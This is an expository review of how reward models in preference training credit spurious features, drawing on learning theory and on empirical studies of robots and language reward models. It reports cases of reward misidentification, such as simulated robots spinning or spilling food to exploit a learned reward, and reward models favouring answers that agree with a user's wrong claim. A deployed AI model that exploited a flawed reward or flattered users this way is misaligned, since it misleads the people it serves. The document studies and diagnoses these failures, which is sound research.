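The weight on correctness keeps growing, roughly as ln(0.8t) after t updates, so each further gain of 0.7 takes twice as many updates as the one before. By the end of training, the reward model ranks every training pair correctly. It also gives the longer of two equally correct answers a two-in-three chance of being preferred, although the training data contains no such pairs.

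Length's head start mostly disappears with training. On the first update it cuts the credit assigned to correctness by more than half, and five sixths of the remaining credit comes from the fifth of the pairs in which the two features conflict. By the tenth update correctness has more weight than length, and after 1,000 updates the two runs have nearly converged. Blocking therefore fades with enough training if the features sometimes disagree in the data, but lasts if they never do.

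How much training is enough depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose the learner codes length so that the long answer exceeds the short one by 2 instead of 1. Length's contribution to the score after the first update is then 1.2 rather than 0.3, while correctness still contributes 0.5. If training stopped there, the reward model would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one. With further training, length's contribution would still end at ln 2. In this example, the starting weights and the scale affect how fast the contributions change and what they are if training stops early, but only the mix of pairs affects their final values.

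### More data of the same kind

Moya and colleagues analyze the case of unlimited training data. When the gap d is near zero, the logistic curve is almost straight, and with β at 1 the error is roughly ½ − d/4, or ¼·(2 − d). This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate of one quarter and a maximum prediction of 2. For the 80/20 data, the exact solution to this approximation puts a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length, because correctness alone produces the target gap of 2 on every pair. The real loss always rewards a wider gap, and length widens it on 80% of pairs, so length keeps some weight. The approximation assumes gaps well below 1, so it's not surprising that it differs from the real loss at a gap of 2.

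The zero arises because correctness explains every choice in this example. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, training leaves some weight on a spurious feature, meaning one that goes along with good outputs in the training data without making them good. This can happen because winning answers have more of the feature on average, or because the feature varies together with the ones that matter and picks up part of their credit. Both causes depend on where the data comes from, so collecting more data from the same source reduces the random error in the weights but doesn't correct the misplaced credit.

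They also ran experiments in which the weights aren't so simple, starting with a small neural network trained on artificial pairs. When they tested it on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed, its accuracy was about 25%. According to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary for general readers, accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They then used DPO to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as lobby size and building age almost perfectly tracked the better choice in training. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant details carried no information, and 64% when they pointed the wrong way. These results show that a real language model gives credit to features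 that merely correlate with the right ones. However, the hotels are synthetic, and a correlation that close to perfect is a harsh test.

The update rule suggests one remedy, which is to add pairs that differ in one feature but not the other. For example, two equally correct answers of different lengths can be labelled by a coin toss. If length has a weight of 0.69, the reward model gives the longer answer a two-in-three chance of winning. The weight on length changes by the size of the prediction error, so it rises by 0.33 when the longer answer wins the toss and falls by 0.67 when the shorter one does. The average change is −0.17, and the weight on correctness doesn't change. As the weight on correctness grows, the ordinary pairs change the weight on length less and less, while the tied pairs keep pulling it towards zero.

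With such ties in the training data, Moya and colleagues' hotel model scored 87% on the reversed pairs instead of 64%. A tie has no effect on the weights if the reward model already gives both answers the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train only on the ties where the model predicts the largest gap between the two answers' scores, and they get similar reductions with fewer ties than random selection needs.

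### Gradient starvation

Machine-learning researchers found this kind of competition in image classifiers. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named it gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

In their theorem, every example of a class contains one feature, and only a fraction also contain a second, equally predictive feature. If that fraction is a tenth and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every training example, the network is at most 72% confident about an example with only the second feature. They also made every dog photograph in a training set brighter and every cat photograph darker. A network trained on these photographs classified them perfectly but got 43.2% of the unaltered test photographs right, which is worse than guessing.

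Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be how strongly the network responds to feature j when training has finished. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

In words, making feature i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature j. They prove that this happens with two features when the first is stronger and the same examples contain both.

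The proof assumes that the network's output is a linear function of its weights, which is close to true of extremely wide networks. It also assumes two classes, a small amount of weight decay, and only slight overlap between the features. The loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes is the −log σ loss that reward models use. A "feature" here is a direction computed from the network's gradients, and it need not match a property a person would recognise, such as length or correctness.

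The running example shows the same effect when the reward model is trained only on agreeing pairs with a weight decay of 0.1. Learning stops when the credit each feature receives equals what decay removes, so that (1 − σ(d))·Δφᵢ = 0.1·wᵢ. With both differences at 1, each feature contributes 1.06 to the gap. If the difference in length becomes 2, length contributes 2.25 and the contribution of correctness drops to 0.56. Correctness contributes less even though its difference is still 1, because the larger difference in length makes the reward model more confident and leaves a smaller error for the features to share.

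Gradient starvation in this sense is closer to overshadowing than to blocking, because both features are present from the start. Blocking depends on the order in which features are introduced. For a network that is linear in its weights, the loss with weight decay has a single minimum, so training converges to the same weights whichever feature came first. Blocking can therefore appear only before training converges, or when the loss does not have a single minimum.

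Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. In their equations, this removes the terms that link one example's error to another's. In the running example, the output is the gap d, and a penalty of 0.05·d² makes 1.63 the best gap for every pair, whether its features agree or conflict. With the 80/20 data, only weights of 1.63 for correctness and 0 for length give every pair that gap, so the remedy works completely. If the features agree in every pair, any two weights that add up to 1.63 are equally good. A reward model that began with all 1.63 on length would then never learn about correctness, because length would block it completely and permanently.

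The penalty did well on the image tests of the time. In one, handwritten digits came in colours that predicted the right label in training but usually the wrong one in testing. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, with label noise putting the ceiling at 75%. In another, networks classified hair as blond or dark in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. The penalty raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%.

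Pezeshki and colleagues point out that their network still learned to use colour. Its predictions from colour were less confident, and it had also learned the shapes, so shape could determine the prediction when the two conflicted. They used the test conditions to choose settings for the digit task, both for their own method and for those they compared it with. The 68.4% is therefore evidence that the penalty can work, but a poor guide to its performance on an unknown bias. The celebrity result came from a modified penalty with four settings to tune.

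### Which features networks learn first

Strength in Pezeshki and colleagues' sense combines how reliably a feature predicts the label with how easily a network can pick it up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built data sets from two hidden features and varied how predictive and how available each one was. Multiplying a feature by a large number before feeding it in, for instance, made it more available. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted reliance on the less predictive feature as a bias only when the network relied on it more than that classifier did.

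Networks relied too heavily on the feature that was easier to extract, even when it was less predictive (for example, right 85% of the time when the other was right 90%). This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. An image network showed the same bias when the researchers made one coloured shape larger than another. In the running example, a linear model, rescaling length changes the speed of learning but not its end point. Real reward models are deep nonlinear networks, so a feature that is easy to extract, as length presumably is, may keep an advantage that the two-weight example doesn't show.

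Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, do find a bias in linear networks, but it has a different source. Most of the examples in their data cluster around a shortcut, as in a standard set of bird photographs where 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water. They show that the network learns the directions that separate large clusters sooner than other directions, and that these directions also have more influence on the trained network whenever the examples within a cluster vary. Both results are consistent with those of Hermann and colleagues, who subtract whatever reliance the statistics justify. Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can still dominate under spectral decoupling. The result above, where the penalty drove the length weight to exactly zero, depended on a noiseless correctness feature.

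For language models, there is direct evidence about learning speed. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to train the last layer of Llama-2-7B to say whether it would make statements reflecting various personality traits and beliefs, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". They call a trait more distinguishable when the model's internal states for the statements it should accept are farther from those for the statements it should reject. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits. When they trained two traits at once, it also fell faster for the trait their formula gave higher priority. Their main theorem gives only an upper limit on how fast the weights change, so the argument depends heavily on the experiments.

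Features compete for credit when they appear together in the same pair, as length and correctness do. In Im and Li's experiments each trait has its own statements, and getting a statement about kindness right doesn't reduce the error on a statement about utilitarianism. A trait learned later therefore hasn't necessarily lost credit to the one learned first.

### Blocking inside a transformer

The most exact demonstration of blocking in a language-model architecture concerns what a model learns from a prompt while its weights stay fixed. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention to look back at earlier text. Some cheaper variants, called linear attention, keep a running summary of that text and update it with each new token. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that the update in one of these variants, DeltaNet, matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term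 for term. The error in this rule is the difference between what the summary predicts for the current token and what the token carries.

Qiao then derives how strong blocking must be. His index is 1 minus the response to the blocked cue divided by the response in a control group, so 0 means no blocking and 1 means complete blocking. After p presentations of the first cue alone, at a learning rate of α, it equals

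1 − (1 − α)ᵖ

and the length of the second phase doesn't matter. With the rate of 0.2 and the 10 trials from the rat example, this gives 0.893, which matches the fall in cue B's strength from 0.5 to 0.054. Qiao's simulations agreed with the formula to within one part in ten million. Variants that add up associations without an error term gave an index of zero.

The formula requires a compound of two cues to be exactly the sum of those cues. When Qiao broke that condition by rescaling a compound of densely coded cues, the index dropped from 0.942 to 0.672. Soto similarly explains the failures to find blocking in rats by suggesting that an animal may not treat two similar cues together as a simple sum.

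That much follows from the algebra. Qiao also trained small models on ordinary association tasks that included no conditioning experiments, then presented the two phases of the blocking experiment in the prompt. One-layer models with the error-correcting update had a blocking index of 0.084, compared with 0.002 for models that only add up associations. The difference is consistent, but the effect is about a tenth of its theoretical size. It was less reliable with two layers, where one of three training runs produced most of the average. Standard softmax attention, which most language models use, has no exact counterpart among the learning theories, and it showed no more blocking than the models that only add up associations. Even a strong effect in the prompt would tell us little about reward models, which store credit in their weights. Gradient descent trains those weights with a shared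 error, whatever the form of attention.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have put a reward model, or a language model in preference training, through Kamin's two phases. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) trains a recurrent network modelled on the cortex in both phases, and the network learns almost nothing about the second cue. The theory of preference training predicts the same result for a reward model, but the derivation uses only two weights, so it can't tell us how large the effect is in a network with billions of them.

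Such a test would be easy to run. Researchers could train a reward model on pairs of equally correct answers in which the longer one always wins, then on pairs in which the longer answer is also the correct one. They could then measure how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones of the same length. The control group would first train on some other feature, such as formatting, that isn't used in the second phase. This would equalise the amount of training, as cue C did in the rat experiments.

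A pretrained language model complicates the comparison with Kamin's rats because it probably represents correctness and length before it sees any preference data, perhaps with very different strengths. Those initial representations would affect the result, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the features swapped, introducing correctness first and length second. If each feature blocked the other equally well, the shared error would be the likely explanation. If only length blocked the other feature, its availability would be a better explanation.

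## Which features do trained reward models credit?

No one has trained a reward model in Kamin's two phases, but researchers have measured which features reward models credit after ordinary training. The clearest measurements come from simulated robots, because researchers write the true reward for these tasks and can compare the learned reward with it.

### Robots with a known reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they took a robot that performed well, mixed random actions into its behaviour, and recorded 324 attempts of varying quality. They used the true reward to label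 the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a small neural network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss to predict reward, and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

In table cells with two numbers, the number before the slash is for the policy trained on the learned reward, and the number after it is for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Score under learned reward | Score under true reward | Success rate |
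|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward ranked nearly all the new pairs correctly, but it scored the failing policies above the successful ones. The failures therefore came from the reward itself rather than from poor optimization of it. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification.

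In Reacher, the arm learned to spin very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward in the recorded attempts, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. As a made-up example, suppose that weight is 0.05 and the recorded attempts differ in speed by at most 2. Speed then adds at most 0.1 to the gap in predicted reward between two attempts, which rarely changes their order. But a policy that spins 200 units faster than anything in the recordings gains 10, more than it could get by reaching the target.

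In Feeding, the learned reward credited the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so it kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's head. Almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance predicted success about as well as the absolute distance.

In Reacher, the reward model's inputs include joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misplaced credit was on a distance that the true reward does use.

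When the simulated rater sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, only about 3% of the labels were wrong. The policies became much worse, but accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual check, stayed as high as with perfect labels. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Under the update rule for pairs, a wrong label credits whatever features the worse attempt had more of, which can include irrelevant ones.

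Hiding a relevant feature did the most damage. In a separate comparison on Feeding, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that the labels depended on, and 4% of the time when it could not observe the food. Without the food observation, the reward model credited features it could observe, including the distance to the mouth and one of the joint angles, and the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. The policy itself did not need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward without any view of the food succeeded 99% of the time.

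Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. More data from the same source helped only where the recordings contained what the learner was missing. In Itch Scratching, the true reward requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force, all at once. Larger networks and perfect labels didn't help either. Adding one ready-made input that recorded whether a scratch had just taken place raised performance sharply. The original inputs already contained enough information to work this out, but the network credited simpler features instead.

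Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds, each with a false cue. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Good attempts go straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, even though stopping anywhere would calm it. In others, the goal is in the same place 90% of the time during training, or most of the keys the agent has to fetch are yellow.

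Ordinary preference training failed in 6 of 25 runs with different random seeds. On a lava-crossing task, returns averaged 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, so some runs learned the goal and others learned the cue. When the data barely distinguish two features, chance can determine which one the model credits.

Their remedy has the rater compare the attempts whose ranking is most uncertain, and sorts those attempts into a full order so that each answer implies many others. This cut the failures to 2 in 25, though with so few runs the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary training needed 1,500 comparisons to match the consistency this method reached with 300. More data does help here, presumably because a larger sample includes more recordings of the agent stopping short of the goal.

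### Five language reward models

Although nobody can write down the true reward for a whole answer in English, researchers can change one property of an answer and see how its score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models this way. Three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI are recent and score near the top of the standard benchmark RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model that OpenAssistant released in 2023.

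To test length, researchers had a language model solve school mathematics problems many times and kept one correct and one wrong solution to each, both averaging under 200 words. They then had the same model write a longer version of each correct solution, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution, after the fix described below |
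|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The older model does no better than chance when the solutions are of similar length and does well when the correct one is longer, so on these problems it credits length, not correctness. The developers of the four recent models curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and these models now score a correct solution lower for being long, by 25 points in the case of AllenAI's model.

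The rewriting prompt asked for more explanation and context as well as more words, so the long solutions may also be more informative. Fein and colleagues count sensitivity to length as a bias only if it changes whether a correct answer beats a wrong one. They lengthened only correct solutions, which makes the older model look better than it is, because it would presumably prefer a long wrong solution to a short correct one just as readily.

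The fix works on the reward model's internal state at the last token. The researchers average this state over long correct solutions and over short ones, and take the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then replace each state h by

h − (p·h)·p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. Whatever weight the final layer had on that direction then no longer affects the score. The gap between short and long solutions fell from between 8 and 34 points to between 1 and 6, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed (70.1% to 69.3%). The older model went back to guessing, since taking credit away from length doesn't give any to correctness.

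The same method removed most of a bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered its win rate against a wrong answer by an average of 23 points. After the correction, the average effect was under 4 points in every model. The corrected models still usually scored the plain answer higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged answer higher on questions they got wrong.

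Biases based on an answer's position in a list were harder to remove. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the older model's accuracy across the four positions from 28 points to 4. For the recent models, the standard deviation was between 8 and 17 points before the correction and between 6 and 16 after it.

The preference for agreeing with the user largely remained after the correction. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model ranked correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then scored an answer that agreed with the user highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting the direction for agreement lowered this rate for one Skywork model from 37% to 16% on a set of reasoning tasks. But correct suggestions also fixed the model's mistakes less often, in 17% of cases instead of 57%. A user's suggestion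 is often evidence about the answer, and these networks seem to represent credit for using that evidence and credit for giving in along the same direction.

They also tested whether reward models credit the style of a particular language model. For each of 4,800 answers, they calculated how much more probable the text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated that with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers argue that no single direction can remove this bias because style is tangled up with content. This tangling also affects their measurement, since text that is more probable under Qwen might simply be better.

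### Pairs that formatting alone can sort

A reward model could learn to favor one model's style because of how developers build preference data. Some developers take answers from a large and a small model in the same family and label the larger model's answer as better, instead of having a judge compare answers from many models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects irrelevant features.

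Suppose a share p_c of the chosen answers contain a bulleted list, and a share p_r of the rejected ones. Someone who looks only for lists, and guesses when both answers or neither have one, will pick the chosen answer with probability

½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|

If the large model uses lists 90% of the time and the small one 30%, the list-spotter is right 80% of the time. The simple learner from earlier sections starts with all weights at zero, so its error is ½ on every pair. The average difference in this feature between chosen and rejected answers is p_c − p_r, so the feature's credit on the first update is η·½·(p_c − p_r). Apart from the learning rate η, this is how far the list-spotter's accuracy is above chance. With a fixed pair of models, adding more prompts doesn't change this advantage. Drawing the two answers from a varied pool of models shrinks it, because the same model sometimes writes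 the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one.

Curci and colleagues regenerated the answers in an existing preference dataset with five such pairs of models. The chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time in the two Qwen pairs and 87% in the Gemma pair, compared with 55% in the original data, which used many models and a judge. By the calculation above, length would receive about six times as much credit on the first update from the Qwen pairs as from the original data.

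In the two pairs from the OLMo family, the chosen answer was longer slightly less than half the time, but formatting still predicted which answer was chosen. The researchers trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the result, but not length. It scored 83% on one pair of models and 100% on another. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.

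They then used DPO to train six small language models on the data from one of the Qwen pairs, and trained the same models on the original data for comparison. Average benchmark scores changed by between −3.0 and +1.6 points with the Qwen data, and rose by between 0.5 and 3.8 points with the original data. Yet models trained on data from a single pair of generators were about 27 percentage points more accurate on their training pairs. Blocking or gradient starvation would produce this pattern if formatting already separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

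The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the original data also had a judge, whose labels may be better. The researchers couldn't strip the irrelevant features from such a varied dataset, so they tested the idea indirectly by drawing answers from nine models without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four models they trained. The best case rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, still well short of the 3.8 points from the judged data. Formatting shortcuts probably explain part of the shortfall, and poorer labels may explain much of the rest.

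### Why length and style earn so much

A network can measure length or formatting by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines the biases it corrects as numbers of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Checking whether an answer is correct can mean solving the problem. In the four recent reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, a linear classifier reading the final internal state separated long from short solutions almost perfectly (at least 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing). A classifier of the same kind scored only 0.57 to 0.77 at separating agreement with a user's wrong claim from agreement with a right one. The final layer can put weight directly on a property that is as easy to read from the state as length is. These measurements come from trained reward models, so training may have created some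 of the difference.

Length also differs in almost every pair, whereas two answers are often both correct or both wrong. Suppose correctness differs in 30% of pairs, and raters pick the correct answer in 90% of those. The average difference in correctness between chosen and rejected answers is then 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24, and correctness gets a credit of 0.12 on the first update (with η = 1). Suppose length differs in every pair and raters pick the longer answer 65% of the time. The average difference in length is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and length gets a credit of 0.15. Length gets more credit even though correctness predicts the raters' choice much more reliably in pairs where correctness differs.

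As in the 80/20 example, this can happen even if raters don't care about length. Stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better, as the larger Qwen models do.

### Is the credit for length a mistake?

Early work treated reward models' preference for longer answers as a flaw. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 answers against their lengths and found that longer answers tended to score higher. It called this contrary to human intent, because length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether length should have some weight.

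The studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) find that annotators tend to pick the longer answer. A reward model that credits length may therefore be predicting its raters accurately, whether or not the raters are right. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) splits the preferences of language models acting as judges into desirability, which covers things like correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information in the answer. In its experiments, length affected the verdicts through the amount of information. On this account, information deserves the credit, and length is a proxy that stops working once a policy learns to pad its answers.

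In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better from AI judges, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote it. Longer medical answers might well be more complete. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were longer even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety, and that preference was negatively related to performance on those criteria. In that setting, at least some of the credit for length is undeserved, and the mistake is in the choices themselves, so a reward model that learned them perfectly would repeat it.

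People don't always prefer longer answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the one they chose and at least as heavily formatted. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compared correct answers that reached the solution directly with correct answers that backtracked, and found a strong preference for the shorter, direct ones.

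The value of length therefore seems to depend on the prompt, which a single weight can't express. Suppose the longer answer wins 80% of the time on half the prompts, where people want detail, and 30% of the time on the other half. Overall it wins 55% of the time, so a learner with one weight for length settles at ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and predicts the rater's choice correctly 55% of the time. With separate weights of 1.4 for the first half and −0.8 for the second, it could be right 75% of the time. Forcing the single weight to zero raises the error rate from 20% to 50% on the prompts where people want detail.

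In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) attribute length bias to the false assumption that people always prefer longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites their finding that two standard corrections made rewards less dependent on length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer answer. The corrections therefore removed some credit that length deserved.

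Measured length bias also depends on whether researchers compare answers across prompts or within the same prompt. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of several hundred open-ended prompts with their five reward models. The average absolute correlation between length and reward was 0.32 across all prompts together and 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The first figure is presumably higher because some prompts draw longer answers and also get higher scores whichever answer the reward model sees. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation bears on which answer wins. A plot that puts thousands of answers on one chart, like the one in *Loose lips sink ships*, can therefore make a reward model look more biased towards length than its choices are.

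## Can feature attribution reveal what was credited?

Feature attribution is any method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a score. Correlating reward with length, as Fein and colleagues did, is a simple version. People use the results to answer three different questions: what the reward model's score depends on, what the training labels depended on, and what the labellers cared about.

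The features a reward model relies on can differ from the ones its raters cared about. For example, the reward model that began with a weight of 3 on length ended with 3.35 on length and 0.35 on correctness after 10 updates on pairs in which the correct answer was always longer. A perfect attribution method would return those two weights, which accurately describe the score. But the raters ignored length and always picked the correct answer. Blocking left correctness with less than a tenth of the total weight.

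Raters who always picked the longer answer would have made the same choices on these pairs, so neither the model nor the labels can show which feature the raters cared about. Finding out requires collecting labels on pairs where the two features conflict or asking the raters.

### What people value and what they reward

Asking raters has its own problems, because people may judge a quality they care about by some other feature. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities, such as factuality, safety and creativity, mattered to them. The participants then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one.

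Length had the strongest association with the ratings, though the survey had no question about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for similarity to the prompt and 0.05 for cautionary phrases, the text measure intended as a proxy for safety. People who said they cared more about a quality gave hardly any more weight to its text measure (0.09 points on average, p = 0.30).

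Stated priorities did predict the ratings when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each language model, with an average effect of 0.93 points. People who valued a quality tended to prefer the models that others found strong on it, which suggests that people have some idea of what they want. Similarly, people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

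Participants also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative. So a rater can care about facts and still produce labels that depend partly on length. An attribution method that found credit for length would be accurate about the model and the labels but misleading about what the rater values.

### Regression on labelled features

The most direct way to study the score is to label the features of many answers and fit the scores to the labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a reward model from OpenAssistant, using 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text as having or lacking 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to teach. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features, meaning properties such as eloquence and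 positive sentiment that the model might learn by accident. They then fitted

r = αᵢ + Σ β_f · x_f + error

where x_f is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise. The constant αᵢ absorbs whatever the two texts in pair i have in common, including the prompt. The coefficient β_f is the number of points by which the score rises when feature f is present and the other labelled features stay the same.

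They fitted the same equation to an earlier version of the reward model, which had trained on three other datasets but not this one. From the earlier version to the later one, the coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2. This comparison comes closer to measuring credit than a single regression does, since credit is a change in weight. It still doesn't show why the coefficient for eloquence fell. Eloquent answers may have lost to plainer ones in the new pairs, or a feature that overlaps with eloquence may have taken some of its weight.

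Regression is least reliable when features are correlated. Revel and colleagues follow standard practice and drop any feature that the others predict with an R² above 0.8 (R² is the share of a variable's variation that a fit accounts for). Suppose a reward model has a weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on length, and the correct answer is longer in 95% of pairs. If each difference is coded as +1 or −1, the correlation between the two features is 0.9 and R² is 0.81, so the analyst must drop one. If the analyst drops correctness, the regression gives length a coefficient of 0.9, although length has no effect on the reward. The same error occurs when the analyst never included a relevant feature.

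Some labels changed when a different language model did the labelling. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, so the coefficients for the target features depend on the remaining 27%.

Where the trained model and the human labels disagree, regression can't show which is wrong. The model ranked 26% of the pairs against the human choice. GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the model ranked the same way as the humans both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it ranked the opposite way both times. Perhaps many of the human labels in the second group were mistakes, or perhaps both models' rankings reflect an idea of helpfulness that the raters didn't hold.

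### Linear reliance

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a general definition for coefficients of this kind. Collect the features into a vector Φ. The linear reliance of the score r on those features is

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ · E[Φ·r]

where E is an average over some chosen distribution of prompts and answers. These are the coefficients of the best linear fit, the one with the smallest average squared error on that distribution. If the score really is a weighted sum of the listed features, g equals the weights whatever the distribution. For other models it depends on which answers the analyst averages over.

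For example, suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to any answer that is correct, long or both, and 0 to an answer that is neither. The model treats the two features identically. We then fit g₁·φ₁ + g₂·φ₂ to its scores on two sets of answers, where φ₁ is correctness and φ₂ is length, coded 0 or 1 as before.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 40% | 40% |
| Correct, short | 20% | 10% |
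| Wrong, long | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong, short | 30% | 30% |
| Linear reliance on correctness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Linear reliance on length | 0.43 | 0.71 |

An analyst would report that the model relies mainly on correctness in set A and mainly on length in set B, although the model is the same and the two features are positively correlated to the same degree in both sets. The difference comes from the conflicting answers. Short correct answers isolate the effect of correctness, and long wrong answers isolate the effect of length. The feature with more of these answers gets the larger coefficient, and the other feature's coefficient absorbs most of the misfit on answers that are both long and correct.

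Training a policy changes which answers the reward model scores, so coefficients from a benchmark may not hold for the answers the trained policy writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses this gap to prove that an audit on a fixed set of answers can't certify a correction.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

When features are correlated in the data, one way to separate their effects is to change a single feature of an answer and see how the score changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else, but it often made other changes too, such as correcting typos.

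The solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the answer twice, first to flip the attribute and then to flip it back. The estimate is the difference between the two rewrites' scores and doesn't use the original's. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the effect of the corrections cancels.

The researchers tested single and double rewrites on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, and its second, which started with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of 0. As the researchers put typos into more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison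 of average scores both moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

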